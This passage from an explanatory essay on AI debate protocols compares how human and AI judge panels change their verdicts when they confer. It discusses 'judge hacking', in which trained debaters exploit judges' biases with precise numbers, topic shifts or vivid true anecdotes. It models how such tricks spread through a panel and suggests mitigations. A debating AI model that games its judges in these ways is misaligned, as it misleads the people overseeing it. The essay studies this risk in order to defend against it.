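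GPT also appealed more to personal autonomy and direct communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathetic dialogue. If the model least likely to change its verdict usually wins over the others, the panel's verdicts will tend to reflect that model's values.

GPT was much more easily swayed when the models answered in turn. In that format, a model could see another's verdict before giving its own, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT and Gemini conformed strongly compared with Claude. So GPT could resist almost every argument once it had given a verdict, yet follow the first model's verdict if it had not yet answered. Organisers of human panels face a similar trade-off, since a first ballot may make judges less willing to change their minds, but without one they may follow whoever speaks first.

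### What may not apply to people

AI panels are not good substitutes for human ones, because copies of a model share their training and so tend to share their errors. Five randomly drawn people have lived different lives and are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. In this respect a human panel is closer to Carro and colleagues' diverse panels, the only ones whose accuracy rose during discussion. But those panels combined different models and invented profiles, and nobody knows whether that kind of diversity resembles the differences among real people.

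AI judges also bring little experience of their own to a discussion. The main argument for letting judges confer about the health assistant is that they can share experience, so we learn little about that argument from tests on AI panels or on people discussing black holes.

Human judges also seem less easily swayed than AI judges. About one in ten of Carro and colleagues' human judges switched during discussion, whereas AI judges in the minority of a uniform panel of three switched about a quarter of the time, even when they didn't have to agree. The comparison is rough because the human figure includes judges in both the majority and the minority. The human judges also chatted only briefly, with strangers they would never meet again.

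The conformity results probably carry over best, because they match what earlier experiments found in people. The AI experiments show in more detail what happens to the minority's correct answers.

### When one debater is misleading

Debaters trained on judges' verdicts can learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking. They can do this without telling an obvious lie. For example, a debater might learn that judges trust precise numbers, or that they forget a rebuttal if the next speech changes the subject.

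Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also predict that a jury of any size will preserve the error if its members share a bias. Carro and colleagues' results with uniform AI panels fit that prediction, because a majority instructed to hold a false belief usually returned a false verdict.

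Conferring could help if one judge sees through a trick and warns the rest, but it could hurt if a judge who has fallen for the trick repeats it persuasively. Suppose a trick has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of five judges.

| How the panel reaches its verdict | Chance that the trick wins |
|---|---|
| Judges vote alone and their errors are independent | 16.3% |
| Judges vote alone and the trick fools all of them or none | 30% |
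| Judges confer, and anyone who sees through the trick convinces the rest | 0.2% |
| Judges confer, and anyone who falls for the trick convinces the rest | 83.2% |

The last two rows again assume that judges are fooled independently of one another. Real panels fall between these extremes, depending on whether judges can expose a trick more easily than they pass it on.

The human data weakly suggest that discussion corrects wrong judges slightly more easily than it misleads right ones. Across the groups that conferred with people and those that conferred with AI models, 95 judges were wrong after the debate and 137 were right. Discussion corrected 15 of the 95 (16 percent) and misled 13 of the 137 (9 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. It also had almost no effect on overall accuracy, because more judges were right than wrong before they conferred.

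These judges also never faced a debater trained to exploit them. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement and did no training, so they say their results concern average cases rather than worst cases. They cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained against an AI judge learned to exploit it, even as accuracy in mathematics improved. A debater that has practised on thousands of similar panels may therefore exploit a panel that copes with ordinary debaters.

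On the health-assistant question, judges could expose some tricks more easily than others. If a debater invents a statistic about teenagers who stop seeking advice, a judge who works in a clinic may recognise the error and explain it. But a debater can also win by describing one frightened girl so vividly that nobody thinks about the parents. If every word is true, a judge who objects can say only that the story influenced the others too much, and they may reply that its influence was appropriate.

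Wang and colleagues' results suggest a way to use what individual judges notice even if it doesn't come up in discussion. Before the first ballot, each judge could list the statements that seemed false or misleading, and the organisers could give everyone the combined list without names. All the judges would then see concerns that only one of them had thought of. The list could also spread mistaken concerns, so someone would have to check the factual claims on it.

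### Human panels and questions of value

Carro and colleagues left out value questions because a change of view on them wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment. Their earlier work on subjective questions had measured how persuasive the debaters were, not whether the judges reached better verdicts. They plan to study these questions in a separate paper, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

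Carro and colleagues' human judges conferred after an AI debate, but only about facts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's AI models deliberated about values, but without a debate to judge. Even together, the two results don't show what a human panel would do with the privacy proposal. Its members would have more to tell one another than the judges of the supersonic aviation debate did, which might make discussion more useful. They might also feel more group pressure, since Mendelberg's review found that norms matter more when people discuss values. For either reason, discussion might change the panel's vote more than it did in Carro and colleagues' study, where it had little effect.
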